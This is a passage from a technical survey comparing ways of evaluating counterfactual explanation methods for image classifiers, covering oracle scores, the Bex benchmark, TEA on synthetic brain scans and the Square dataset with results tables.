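The gradient method's changes to faces were tiny and looked adversarial. Such changes are supposed to score low, but 82.8% of the method's successful flips also worked on the oracle, compared with 89.9% for ECINN. The comparison favoured the gradient method, because the oracle had the same architecture as the convolutional network that this method explained and differed only in its random starting weights. ECINN explained an invertible network, so its changes had to carry over to a different kind of classifier.

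The gradient method's oracle score on MNIST depended heavily on the evaluation networks. It fell from 73.4% to 48.3% when Hvilshøj and colleagues changed the pixel scale and retrained the networks, even though the counterfactuals stayed the same. ECINN's score fell only from 93.1% to 91.9%. The gradient method's large drop suggests that many of its counterfactuals lie close to a decision boundary that varies slightly between networks.

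Even a perfect oracle would not detect unnecessary changes. On FakeMNIST, an edit that moved the dot to the right pixel and also turned the 4 into a 9 would get the maximum score. The oracle score is therefore closer to recall than to precision on the known features.

The Label Variation Score, which measures how much separate classifiers' predictions change for each kind of label, can detect some of these extra changes. CelebA-HQ suits this score because every face has 40 yes-or-no labels. Hvilshøj and colleagues scored the makeup label and four others. They expected "lipstick" and "attractive" to change along with makeup, and "high cheekbones" and "smiling" to change less.

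ECINN's counterfactuals had a large effect on makeup, lipstick and attractiveness, and a small effect on cheekbones and smiling. The prototype-guided method had a smaller effect on all five labels, including makeup, which fits its low oracle score. A low score on an unrelated label is a good sign only if the score on the target label is high, since a method that changed nothing would score low on every label.

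This pattern matches the pictures, and of all the scores, this one comes closest to counting the right features. But it works because someone decided beforehand which labels should change. It requires a list of relevant labels instead of a list of relevant pixels, and whether lipstick belongs on that list is debatable. If a classifier detects makeup from the eyes alone, a counterfactual that also adds lipstick misrepresents the classifier, even though the lipstick score will look reasonable.

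### Five methods and every target class

Kareem and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2026. They trained nine neural networks, six on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They ran five methods on 100 images for each possible target class. Two methods came from Alibi, the software library of Van Looveren and Klaise: a gradient search loosely based on the one by Wachter and colleagues, and the prototype-guided method. The other three, Min-Edit, C-Min-Edit and PIECE, search among the images that a generative network can produce.

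Besides IM1 and IM2, they computed two other measures of plausibility. One is the average structural similarity between the counterfactual and a sample of training images from the target class. The other is Moran's I, a statistic from geography that they proposed as a check on images:

$$I = \frac{n}{W}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_j-\bar{x})}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of pixels, $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, $\bar{x}$ is the average pixel value, $w_{ij}$ is 1 if pixels $i$ and $j$ touch and 0 otherwise, and $W$ is the sum of all $w_{ij}$. The result is near 1 if neighbouring pixels have similar values, near 0 if values are scattered at random, and near −1 for a checkerboard. In one example, the original image of a 7 scored 0.723. The prototype-guided method's attempt to turn it into a 3 scored 0.451, mainly because of a checkerboard pattern in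 one corner.

These are the averages on MNIST, for counterfactuals that reached the target class:

| Method | IM1 (lower is better) | IM2 (lower is better) | Similarity to target class (higher is better) | Moran's I (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Min-Edit | 3.31 | 0.109 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Min-Edit | 3.46 | 0.108 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| PIECE | 3.03 | 0.088 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Gradient | 1.60 | 0.111 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
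| Prototype-guided | 1.08 | 0.253 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

The prototype-guided method is the most plausible by IM1 and the least plausible by the other three scores. Its IM1 score may be partly due to its design, since it already uses an autoencoder to steer the search. The IM1 averages are also unreliable. PIECE has a mean of 3.03 and a standard deviation of 10.57, and because IM1 can't be negative, a few values must be very large. On CIFAR-10, as on faces, the averages barely differ, with all five methods between 1.02 and 1.08.

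The measures don't agree on individual images either. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the images in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Low IM1 and high similarity to the target class are both good, so agreement between them would give a correlation near −1. The correlation was 0.014 over 22,877 MNIST counterfactuals and −0.066 over 12,353 on CIFAR-10. Moran's I and similarity agreed slightly more, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.17, where agreement would give a value near 1.

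Moran's I also has the weakness that Hvilshøj and colleagues found in other scores. On MNIST, the gradient method made the smallest changes, and its counterfactuals had a Moran's I close to that of the original images. Kareem and colleagues warn that this doesn't make them plausible.

Whether a method succeeded depended heavily on the target class. On MNIST, PIECE reached the intended class in 27% of attempts, but it reached at least one target class for 79% of the images. For the prototype-guided method, the figures were 67% and 100%. PIECE succeeded most often at turning a 4 into a 9 (57%) and least often at turning a 7 into a 6 (9%). Some failures were due to the time limit, and excluding attempts that ran out of time raises these two rates to 78% and 17%.

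The effect matters for earlier results because the prototype-guided method normally targets the class whose prototype is nearest to the input. Van Looveren and Klaise evaluated it that way, while Hvilshøj and colleagues chose the target at random, which is a harder test.

Kareem and colleagues break down only the success rates by target class, so their results don't show directly how much the target changes the plausibility scores. The target probably affects the average scores indirectly, because each average covers only successful attempts, and PIECE's successes come disproportionately from easy pairs such as 4 and 9. PIECE's good scores on MNIST therefore come from an easier set of tasks than those of C-Min-Edit, which reached the target in 69% of attempts. The methods also didn't all explain exactly the same classifiers. Some ran in one programming framework and some in another, and the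 two versions of a network differed in accuracy by up to about five percentage points on CIFAR-10.

### Conclusions a proxy can support

Hvilshøj and colleagues recommend reporting several scores together, in particular FID to measure realism and the Label Variation Score to check whether the intended change carries over to other classifiers. If two methods do equally well on both, the elastic-net distance can show which one changes the image less. It makes sense to compare distance last, because a large distance counts against a method only when another method achieved the same change with a smaller one.

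*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* goes further and reports no FID or distance scores. It rejects distance because many small changes spread over an image score well but tell the user nothing, while a readable counterfactual clearly changes one thing. The paper still uses a second classifier as a check, but acknowledges that a pattern that fools every classifier trained on the same data would pass. The gradient method's 82.8% on faces suggests that this is a practical concern.

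A low oracle score means only that a change is specific to one classifier, and the change may still explain that classifier well. For example, if a classifier had learned to detect makeup from the background and the oracle had not, even a faithful counterfactual would get a low oracle score.

The flip rate does not have this ambiguity if it counts only changes to the intended class. The prototype-guided method failed to change the prediction for 19% of the faces, and those failures would not be explanations even if we knew the relevant features.

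## Synbols: images fully described by their attributes

The Label Variation Score misses changes in unlabelled attributes, and the 40 labels in CelebA, the usual face dataset, describe only part of each photograph. If a counterfactual for a smile classifier also dims the lighting or lowers the contrast, no label records the change. Some labels, such as "Attractive", are subjective, so nobody can say for certain whether a counterfactual changed them.

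*Explaining Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Velazquez, Rodriguez et al., 2023) raises both objections and offers a benchmark, Bex, in which a short list of attributes completely describes each image. The lead author's doctoral thesis, *Towards Robustness in Computer-based Image Understanding* (Velázquez Dorta, 2023), gives the full design and results.

### Odd and even characters

Bex takes its images from Synbols, a tool that Lacoste, Rodríguez and colleagues (2020) introduced. Synbols draws Unicode characters in many fonts as low-resolution images. Each image in Bex has seven attributes: character (one of 48), font (one of 48), background colour (one of two), horizontal position, vertical position, rotation and size.

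The character alone determines the class. The 48 characters are numbered, and the class is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones. Some fonts appear more often with one class than with the other, which makes the font a spurious feature. The remaining attributes are unrelated to the class. The character also has 5% noise, added to encourage the classifier to rely on the font as well.

The benchmark has four settings, which combine 6 or 10 spurious fonts with a correlation of 0.5 or 0.95 between these fonts and the class. The thesis sometimes calls the fonts "correlated attributes", but they are values of a single attribute, the font. A method is more likely to find a spurious font by chance when there are more of them, and the classifier relies on them more when the correlation is stronger.

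### Trivial counterfactuals

A developer who tests a smile classifier learns little from a counterfactual that puts a smile on a serious face. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, call such a counterfactual trivial because it changes the attribute the classifier is meant to detect. If adding sunglasses or changing the skin colour flips the decision, the developer has found a fault to fix.

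Their method, DiVE, searches for non-trivial counterfactuals. It compresses the image into a list of latent values and looks for small changes to that list that flip the classifier. To avoid trivial changes, it estimates the influence of each latent value $z_i$ by its Fisher information, which is the average of

$$\left(\frac{\partial \ln p(y\mid z)}{\partial z_i}\right)^2,$$

where $p(y\mid z)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $y$. DiVE then holds the most influential values fixed, on the assumption that they encode the attribute being classified. For a classifier that relies mainly on a spurious feature, this assumption is wrong, and DiVE could freeze the values that the developer most needs to see.

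Checking whether a counterfactual is trivial requires knowing whether the person in the new picture is really smiling. Rodríguez and colleagues used a second classifier as an oracle and counted a counterfactual as non-trivial if the two classifiers disagreed about it. For a "Young" classifier, 51% of the counterfactuals from the best version of DiVE were non-trivial, compared with 19% for xGEM+, an older gradient search given the same image-generating architecture as DiVE, and 5% for Progressive Exaggeration.

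Human judges saw a much smaller difference. Rodríguez and colleagues showed counterfactuals to 20 people. By their judgments, 41.9% of those from the best version of DiVE fooled the classifier without changing the attribute, compared with 38.4% for xGEM+. This test covered all 40 attributes, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with those for "Young". But the people's answers correlated with the oracle's at only 0.17 to 0.37, depending on the method, so the oracle is a poor substitute for a person. With Synbols, neither a person nor an oracle is needed, because the character number determines the class.

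### How the benchmark counts successes

Write $z$ for the attributes of an image, $f(z)$ for the classifier's decision on the image drawn from them, and $g(z)$ for the class under the odd-even rule. A counterfactual has attributes $z'$, and it must stay close to the original:

$$\|z'-z\|_1 \le r.$$

Among the close ones, Bex accepts two kinds. A non-causal flip changes the classifier's decision but not the true class:

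$$f(z')\neq f(z) \quad\text{and}\quad g(z')=g(z).$$

A causal flip changes the true class, but the classifier doesn't respond:

$$f(z')=f(z) \quad\text{and}\quad g(z')\neq g(z).$$

If both change, the counterfactual is trivial and Bex discards it. Causal flips would count as failed attempts under the flip rate. Velázquez Dorta includes them because they also reveal a fault in the classifier, such as still predicting "dog" after the dog has been removed.

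Bex's test for a successful counterfactual differs slightly from DiVE's. Suppose sunglasses cause a smile classifier to misclassify a photograph, and removing them corrects the decision. DiVE's test rejects this counterfactual because the classifier and the oracle now agree. Bex would accept an equivalent counterfactual because the decision changed and the true class did not.

A method could still raise its score by returning the same change many times with small variations, so Bex counts only distinct changes. It accepts the smallest successful change $z'-z$, then goes through the rest in increasing order of size. It accepts each one that is roughly at right angles to all those already accepted (the cosine of the angle between them is within a threshold $\tau$ of 0) or roughly opposite to one of them (the cosine is within $\tau$ of −1). The score for one input, $S_\#$, is the number of accepted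 changes.

In an invented example, the input shows character 12, so its true class is 0, and the classifier also predicts 0. Only three attributes vary, each with a single coordinate, and $\tau$ is 0.1. Moving to a neighbouring character is a step of 0.5.

| Counterfactual | Change in (character, font, rotation) | Classifier's decision | True class | Precision against the odd-even rule | Bex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
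| New font | (0, 0.6, 0) | 0 → 1 | stays 0 | 0 | accepted |
| New font, slight rotation | (0, 0.6, 0.2) | 0 → 1 | stays 0 | 0 | repeats the new font |
| Character 13 | (0.5, 0, 0) | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 | trivial |
| Character 11 | (−0.5, 0, 0) | stays 0 | 0 → 1 | 1 | accepted |

The first counterfactual keeps character 12 and changes only the font. The classifier's decision moves from 0 to 1, while the true class is still 12 mod 2, or 0. It is therefore a non-causal flip. The second is one too, but the cosine between it and the first is

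$$\frac{0.6\times0.6}{0.6\times\sqrt{0.6^2+0.2^2}}\approx0.95,$$

so it adds nothing. The change to character 11 is at right angles to the change of font, and the score for this input is 2.

The text of the thesis requires a new change to be distinct from every change already accepted, but the printed pseudocode is looser. It accepts any change that is opposite to one accepted change, even if it duplicates another accepted change. Once a method had made a character both larger and smaller, it could earn another point for every further copy of "smaller".

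### The same change under two scores

Character 13 is the best counterfactual in the table when judged by the features that determine the label, because it changes only the relevant attribute and reaches the target class under both the classifier and the rule. Bex gives it no credit but accepts the new font, which has a precision of 0 and leaves the image in its old class.

Contrary to Bex, *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* treats changes to spurious factors as a defect of existing methods. Avoiding these changes suits someone who wants to see what separates two classes, but it serves developers poorly, because a method that never changes the font can't reveal that the classifier depends on it.

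Scoring against the model ground truth would accept both the new font and character 13 if the classifier uses both attributes. Bex is stricter and excludes whatever the developer already expected. For a refused loan applicant, however, the expected answer may be the useful one, because the applicant can act on "earn more". Velázquez Dorta acknowledges that trivial explanations can be informative and recommends a more flexible definition for such uses.

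### Six explainers and one that knows the answer

The benchmark compares DiVE with five other methods. DiCE, used here in a gradient-based form, searches for several counterfactuals at once and pushes them apart. xGEM does the same search without pushing them apart. Latent-CF follows the gradient until the classifier is confident enough in the new class. Growing Spheres widens a ball around the input until it contains a point of another class, then undoes the smallest changes. StylEx looks for the change that moves the classifier's output furthest.

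A seventh explainer, Informed Search, serves as a reference. It uses knowledge of how the data was generated and changes only the font. The table gives the average score per input and labels each of the four settings by its number of spurious fonts and its correlation. The last column gives the range of trivial counterfactuals across the settings.

| Explainer | 6, 0.5 | 6, 0.95 | 10, 0.5 | 10, 0.95 | Trivial |
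|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed Search | 2.40 | 2.67 | 2.80 | 3.63 | 0% |
| DiCE | 1.18 | 1.17 | 1.13 | 1.19 | 6.7–9.4% |
| xGEM | 1.18 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.16 | 6.4–12.5% |
| StylEx | 1.04 | 1.17 | 1.15 | 1.12 | 1.6–3.4% |
| DiVE | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.4–2.5% |
| Growing Spheres | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 2.0–4.9% |
| Latent-CF | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0% |

The classifiers learned to use the font. With six spurious fonts, Informed Search flipped the decision in 41% of attempts at a correlation of 0.5 and in 77% at 0.95, without ever changing the character. Useful changes therefore existed for the other explainers to find, but on average each found only about one distinct useful change per input. Informed Search found more as the number of fonts and the correlation rose, while the number found by the others stayed the same.

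Trivial answers explain little of the gap, since they never exceed 12.5%, and repetition explains more. xGEM flipped the classifier in 66% to 76% of its attempts, about as often as Informed Search at the higher correlation, but most of its counterfactuals for an input must have been variations on one change. Ranking by flip rate would have put xGEM far above DiCE, which flipped the classifier in about a third of its attempts, although their scores are almost equal.

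The methods reached similar scores in different ways. DiVE changed the font and little else, as its designers intended, but it seldom found a second useful font change. Growing Spheres and StylEx changed one or two attributes, often including the character. Latent-CF changed every attribute slightly, and its results resembled adversarial examples. It never produced a trivial counterfactual, but it had the lowest score.

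Comparing the other methods with Informed Search may make them look worse than they are. Informed Search changes only the font and still scores up to 3.63, so several font changes must count as distinct. A method that found one font change and one useful rotation would score 2, even though it had revealed dependence on more attributes, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a method missed an attribute.

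Some of the other published percentages are inconsistent with each other. Informed Search never changes the true class, so every flip it achieves within the distance limit is a success, and its success rate can't exceed its flip rate. But with six fonts and a correlation of 0.5, the thesis reports a flip rate of 40.6% and a success rate of 67.5% for this method. The two columns must have different denominators, which makes the success rates hard to interpret.

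Velázquez Dorta concludes that the methods perform similarly and that the field has made little progress in recent years. The scores support this for one task. Kareem and colleagues object that the results come from a single synthetic dataset and don't cover all possible decision boundaries. Bex does have only one pair of classes to test, odd and even.

### What the generator contributes

All seven explainers search the same list of attributes and use the same generator, a neural network that turns the list into an image. A second network, the encoder, learned to extract the attributes from Synbols images, and the generator learned to rebuild the images from those attributes. The generator then produced the benchmark's datasets. If either network confuses two fonts, the attributes no longer describe the image exactly.

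Using the same generator for every method makes the comparison fairer, because a method can't win by having a better image model. It also removes much of what distinguishes the methods in practice. Bex tests only the search step of StylEx, and it tests DiVE without DiVE's own latent space. Rodríguez and colleagues found that, on faces, a latent space with better-separated attributes raised the success rate of xGEM+ by 16%. On real photographs, a method has to find such a space itself, so its rank in Bex may not hold there.

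The generator can also make the classifier look worse than it is. Suppose two lists of attributes, one with an odd character and one with an even one, produce the same image. The classifier gives one answer for that image, so it must be wrong about one of the lists. Velázquez Dorta uses this to prove that, for any deterministic classifier that sees only the image, some choice of how often each list occurs reduces its accuracy to zero.

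This affects the causal flips, which made up 26% to 29% of DiCE's successes and 17% to 22% of StylEx's. Some changed a small mark above a letter, and the classifier missed it. Others merged two letters into one or put an accent on a consonant, producing characters that don't exist. These count as classifier errors in the score, although a person might not know the right answer either. Non-causal flips are safer evidence, as long as the generator still draws the original character legibly.

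### Exact counterfactual images of brains

In Bex, the attributes that should change are known, but there is no picture of the correct result to compare with a counterfactual. Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues (2025) make such pictures for brain scans in *Synthetic Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Comprehensive Evaluation of Causal Generative Models*. They use SimBA, a program that deforms a template scan in ways the experimenter specifies. It can render the same simulated person with and without a particular local deformation, keeping everything else the same.

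The dataset contained one 192×192-pixel slice from the brain scan of each of 2,002 simulated people. Every brain had its own overall shape. A local deformation in the left insular cortex distinguished two classes, and the image generators had to leave it unchanged while adding another in the right postcentral gyrus. Half the people were used for training, and the rest were split equally between validation and testing.

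Let $t$ be the correct change, the list of pixel differences between SimBA's two images, and let $m$ be the change that a generator made to the same starting image. The metric, Triangulation of Effectiveness and Amplification (TEA), divides $m$ into a part along $t$ and a part at right angles to it:

$$E=\frac{m\cdot t}{\|t\|_2^2},\qquad A=\sqrt{\|m\|_2^2-\big(E\,\|t\|_2\big)^2}.$$

Effectiveness, $E$, is 1 if the generator made the full intended change, 0 if it made none of that change, and above 1 if it overshot. Amplification, $A$, is the size of everything else it changed. For example, if the correct change to three pixels is $(3,4,0)$ and the generator's change is $(2.4,3.2,2)$, then $E=20/25=0.8$ and $A=\sqrt{20-16}=2$. The generator made four-fifths of the intended change and also altered a pixel that should have stayed the same.

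The ordinary distance from the exact image combines the two errors:

$$\|m-t\|_2^2=(1-E)^2\|t\|_2^2+A^2.$$

A generator that does nothing and one that makes the right change along with many others can therefore be equally far from the correct answer, but TEA distinguishes them. Both numbers are needed because effectiveness alone can be correct even when the change is distributed wrongly across the pixels. If two pixels should each change by 1 and the generator changes only one of them, by 2, $E$ is still 1, but $A$ is about 1.4.

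Stanley and colleagues tested two generators, MACAW and HVAE. In a typical example, MACAW added the deformation but also made changes throughout the brain, with an effectiveness of 0.895 and an amplification of 2.24. HVAE added the deformation and changed almost nothing else apart from one stray pixel, with an effectiveness of 0.994 and an amplification of 1.31. Subtracting the correct change from each generator's change gave a map of its errors.

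Across the test images, most of HVAE's results had an effectiveness near 1, while MACAW's varied more and had higher amplification. Both did worse on unusual brains. MACAW made more unwanted changes to them, perhaps because its training data contained few, while HVAE's intended changes tended to be less accurate.

A separate classifier, trained to detect the added deformation, gave the opposite ranking. It found the deformation in all of SimBA's exact images, 98.0% of MACAW's and 83.9% of HVAE's. It accepted MACAW images with many unwanted changes and rejected some HVAE images whose effectiveness was near 1. The oracle scores used for digits and faces could also be misleading, because even an oracle that makes no mistakes on correct images can misjudge a generator's output.

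TEA compares images pixel by pixel, so a deformation with the right shape but in slightly the wrong place would probably score lower on effectiveness and higher on amplification. The test also covers only one kind of local deformation, and Stanley and colleagues caution that a generator might behave differently on other types of scan.

Their experiment tests image generators, not explanations of a classifier's decision. The experimenter tells the generator which deformation to add, whereas a counterfactual method has to find a change that flips the decision. SimBA's exact image would be a suitable reference only for a classifier that used that deformation and nothing else. Even then, a counterfactual that flipped the decision with half the deformation would have an effectiveness of about 0.5 and could still be a good explanation.

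## The Square dataset: a classifier that learned the wrong feature

Bender and colleagues built a dataset on which the classifier learns to use a feature that does not determine the label. Each image in Square shows a plain square on a plain background. Four numbers fully describe the image: the square's brightness, the background's brightness, and the square's horizontal and vertical position. The label depends only on whether the square's brightness is above 0.5. In the training images, however, a bright square usually comes with a bright background and a dark square with a dark one. The background's brightness is easier to learn because the background covers more pixels and never moves.

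The classifier being explained is a ResNet-18, a standard image network, fine-tuned on these images. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) trained one on 1,000 images in which the brightness of the square and the brightness of the background had a correlation of 0.96. If each is bright half the time, they agree in 98% of images, so only 20 training images contradict the rule "bright background means bright square". Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that a network can easily overfit so few exceptions and keep the wrong rule. When all four combinations of square and background counted equally, the classifier's accuracy was 51.1%, close to the 50% that a rule using only the background would get.

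Researchers call this a Clever Hans classifier, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.

### Two scores for the same counterfactual

Suppose a classifier uses only the background, and the input is a bright square on a bright background. The target class is "dark". The table gives scores for three counterfactuals against the data ground truth (the square) and the model ground truth (the background), treating the brightness of each region as one feature.

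| Change | Flips the decision | Correct | Precision and recall, data | Precision and recall, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darken the background | yes | no | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Darken the square | no | yes | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Darken both | yes | yes | 1/2 and 1 | 1/2 and 1 |

A counterfactual that darkens the background explains this classifier perfectly but scores zero against the data ground truth. One that darkens the square gets a perfect score, even though anyone who knew the labelling rule could produce it without running the classifier. Scoring against the data ground truth therefore favours methods that don't use the model they are supposed to explain.

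Testing every method on the same classifier doesn't remove the problem. A method that always darkens both the square and the background would score 1/2 under either ground truth, while one that always darkens only the background would score 0 under the data ground truth and 1 under the model ground truth. The data ground truth would therefore favor the first method, even though darkening both hides the classifier's fault, since a viewer would assume that the square had mattered.

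The data ground truth is still useful as a second score. A counterfactual that scores high against the model but low against the data reveals a fault in the classifier, while one that scores low against both is a poor explanation. An evaluator with only the data score can't tell these two cases apart.

### Intervening on one feature at a time

The 51.1% accuracy doesn't prove that the classifier uses the background, because random guessing would give about the same figure. A direct check is to change one feature, hold the rest fixed and record the change in the output. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the importance of a component $S_j$ as

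$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j),$$

where $x \setminus S_j$ is the input with that component removed or altered. They start from FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird pictures assembled from parts such as beaks and wings. To measure the importance of the wings, they replace them with whatever background lies behind them and see how far the classifier's score falls.

Suppose the classifier gives a Square image a probability of 0.97 for "bright". If darkening the square lowers this to 0.95, darkening the background lowers it to 0.04, and moving the square leaves it unchanged, the importances are 0.02, 0.93 and 0. Repeating this on many images would show whether the classifier ever relies on the square, for instance when the background is medium grey.

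Whether a feature appears relevant depends on how much the intervention changes it. For tables of numbers, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues divide each feature's range into 100 steps and lower the feature by one step. On Square, lowering the background from 0.90 to 0.89 would hardly affect a confident classifier, so the background would seem irrelevant. An intervention must be large enough to cross the 0.5 threshold to reveal which features a counterfactual should change.

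The altered image should also resemble something the classifier saw in training. FunnyBirds ensures this by including birds with missing parts in its training data. In Square, the altered images are the rare combinations, such as a dark square on a bright background. Adding enough of them to the training data would remove the correlation, and probably also the fault that the dataset is meant to produce. An intervention on Square therefore tests the classifier on combinations that each make up about 1% of its training images.

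Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used their ground truth to test nine explanation methods, but they scored all of them as attribution methods. Even LORE, which can produce counterfactuals, had to be converted into importance scores. On the bird silhouettes, no method's average similarity to the true importances exceeded 0.38, where 1 is perfect. On the tabular data, the gradient method reached 0.98, partly because of how the ground truth was computed, since lowering a feature by one small step approximates the gradient. We can infer little about counterfactual methods from these rankings. The intervention can still be used to test them, and it doesn't require an accurate classifier, since even a poor one uses some features.

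### How Bender and colleagues score a counterfactual

The flip rate counts every attempt, but the next four scores cover successful flips only.

The non-adversarial rate tests whether a flip also works on a copy of the explained classifier. The copy learns to reproduce the classifier's outputs, but starts from different random weights:

$$\text{NA} = \frac{\text{flips that also flip the copy}}{\text{all flips}}.$$

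This resembles the oracle score, but a copy of the classifier should also rely on the background, so it should accept a faithful change that an independent oracle might reject.

The dominant rate measures whether the method changes the feature that the classifier mainly uses. Let $R_{\text{true}}$ be the rate at which the dominant feature outweighs its competitor in the classifier, and $R_{\text{actual}}$ the rate at which the counterfactuals change the dominant feature. Then

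$$\text{DR} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}}}{R_{\text{true}}}.$$

If the background dominates 90% of the time and a method changes it 95% of the time, the dominant rate is 106%. The ideal value is therefore 100%, and a higher value means the method changes the background too often. In the paper's results table, however, higher values count as better.

Sparsity and diversity use the vector $\Delta$ of changes in the underlying features, which for Square are the four numbers that describe the image:

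$$\text{Sparsity} = 1-\frac{\text{avg}(|\Delta|)}{\max(|\Delta|)}, \qquad \text{Diversity} = 1-\cos(\Delta_1,\Delta_2).$$

The average leaves out the largest change. If only the background changes, sparsity is 1. If both brightnesses change equally and the position stays the same, the average of the other three changes is a third of the largest, and sparsity is 2/3. Sparsity doesn't depend on which feature changed or by how much. Diversity compares two counterfactuals for the same input. It is 0 if they change the features in the same proportions and 1 if their changes are at right angles.

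Gain measures whether the counterfactuals help to repair the classifier. A simulated teacher, usually a network trained on data without the spurious correlation, inspects each counterfactual. If the classifier's decision flipped but the true class did not, the image joins the training data with its original label. After retraining,

$$\text{Gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after}-\text{accuracy before}}{\text{error before}},$$

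with accuracy measured on data without the correlation. An increase from 51.1% to 94.5%, for example, is a gain of 43.4/48.9, or 89%. A bright square on a newly darkened background is just the kind of image that helps, so gain rewards changes that score zero against the data ground truth.

Bender, Delzer and colleagues checked that the benefit comes from the teacher's judgement rather than from having more images. A teacher that accepted or rejected counterfactuals at random reduced the classifier to chance performance. Human teachers improved it, as did an automatic teacher that used a mask of the relevant pixels. The mask teacher compared the total change inside the relevant region with the total change outside it, which is equivalent to checking whether the weighted precision against the data ground truth is above one half.

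### Four diffusion-based methods on Square

All four methods in the comparison use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Adding noise to an image and then removing it tends to produce an image like those in the training data, which keeps the search close to realistic images.

DiME adds noise to the input once, then uses the classifier's gradient to steer each step of the noise removal towards the target class. Each step requires a further round of noise removal, so according to *MaskDiME* (2026) the computation grows with the square of the number of steps. FastDiME avoids this by estimating the clean image in a single step, as *FiRe* (2026) explains. ACE runs the kind of search that finds adversarial examples, but passes the gradient through the diffusion model to filter out unrealistic changes. Finally, it restores the original pixels in some regions to limit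 the changes.

The fourth method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), is the one that Bender and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It builds on ACE and works as follows:

1. Train a smoothed copy of the classifier. The training includes adversarial examples, blends of pairs of images, and labels softened to discourage overconfidence, so that the copy's output varies gradually.
2. Add noise to the image, remove it with the diffusion model, and follow the smoothed copy's gradient towards the target class.
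3. After every step, undo changes that repeat an earlier counterfactual for the same input, and restore the original pixels where the image has changed little.
4. Stop when the original classifier assigns the target class with enough confidence.
5. Repeat for a second counterfactual if possible, then group and rank the results.

These are the results on Square, in percent:

| Method | Flip rate | Dominant rate | Non-adversarial rate | Sparsity | Diversity | Gain |
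|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.4 | 36.7 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DiME | 31.9 | 0.0 | 28.4 | 92.0 | 0.4 | 9.3 |
| FastDiME | 24.0 | 7.4 | 36.7 | 87.9 | 1.6 | −3.3 |
| SCE | 100.0 | 103.9 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 93.4 |

The dominant rate comes closest to a score against the model ground truth, and DiME and FastDiME do very badly on it. Bender and colleagues designed Square to detect a bias towards features that cover few pixels. If the square fills a tenth of the image, changing the background adds nine times as much pixel distance as changing the square by the same amount, so a method that penalises distance will tend to leave the background alone. If DiME's changes fell mainly on the square, the data ground truth would have ranked it above SCE.

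SCE's dominant rate of 103.9% also implies that the background doesn't always dominate, because $R_{\text{actual}}$ can't exceed 100% and so $R_{\text{true}}$ is at most 96%. The diversity score supports this. Two counterfactuals at right angles can't both be simple changes of background, so the second must have flipped the decision through something else, presumably the square. If the classifier used only the background, a faithful method would have a diversity near 0, and a high score would be a bad sign.

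### A perfect score from 34 images in 1,000

ACE has the best non-adversarial rate on Square, at 100%, but it flips only 3.4% of inputs. SCE flips every input, and 96.1% of those flips also flip the copy. Out of 1,000 inputs, ACE would therefore flip both the classifier and the copy on 34, and SCE on 961. The non-adversarial rate alone would still rank ACE first, because it leaves out the inputs that a method fails to flip.

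One remedy is to count every attempt, as Bechtoldt and Bender (2026) do in *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable*, a paper on graphs. Their non-adversarial flip rate is the share of all attempts that flip both the explained classifier and a retrained copy, which equals the flip rate multiplied by the non-adversarial rate. On Square, this rate is 96.1% for SCE, 9.1% for DiME, 8.8% for FastDiME and 3.4% for ACE, which drops from first place to last.

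The combined figure doesn't show which of the two rates behind it is low. A value of 9% could come from a method that rarely flips predictions but does so soundly, or from one that flips nearly all of them, mostly with adversarial changes. These faults need different fixes, so a results table should give all three numbers.

Sparsity, diversity and the dominant rate have the same weakness. ACE's sparsity of 99.5% was measured only on the few inputs it flipped, which were probably already close to the decision boundary. A fairer comparison of ACE with SCE would use only the inputs that both methods flipped, and include the number of such inputs.

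Bender and colleagues seem to have been aware of the problem. In a later experiment, they exclude a variant from the ranking because it flips only 2% of inputs. They also write that SCE has the best non-adversarial rate on five of their six tasks, but ACE's rate is higher on two, including Square, so their claim is correct only if ACE's 100% on Square is excluded.

### Faces with a copyright tag

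A second experiment adds a known spurious feature to real photographs from CelebA, where the task is to tell smiling faces from serious ones. Bender and colleagues added a mark resembling a copyright tag to the bottom right corner of images so that it correlated with smiling. In the version that Delzer and Bender describe, every image has the tag, but it is usually bolder on smiling faces. Heatmaps of their classifier's decisions show that the classifier sometimes ignored the mouth completely because of a bold tag.

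Bender and colleagues tested two classifiers, a ResNet-18 and a newer type of image network called a vision transformer. The "flips both" column is the flip rate multiplied by the non-adversarial rate. All figures are in percent.

| Classifier | Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Flips both | Sparsity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 19.0 | 29.3 | 37.8 |
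| ResNet-18 | DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 11.0 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| ResNet-18 | FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-18 | SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 72.5 | 69.6 |
| Transformer | ACE | 59.0 | 54.6 | 32.2 | 64.8 | 16.0 |
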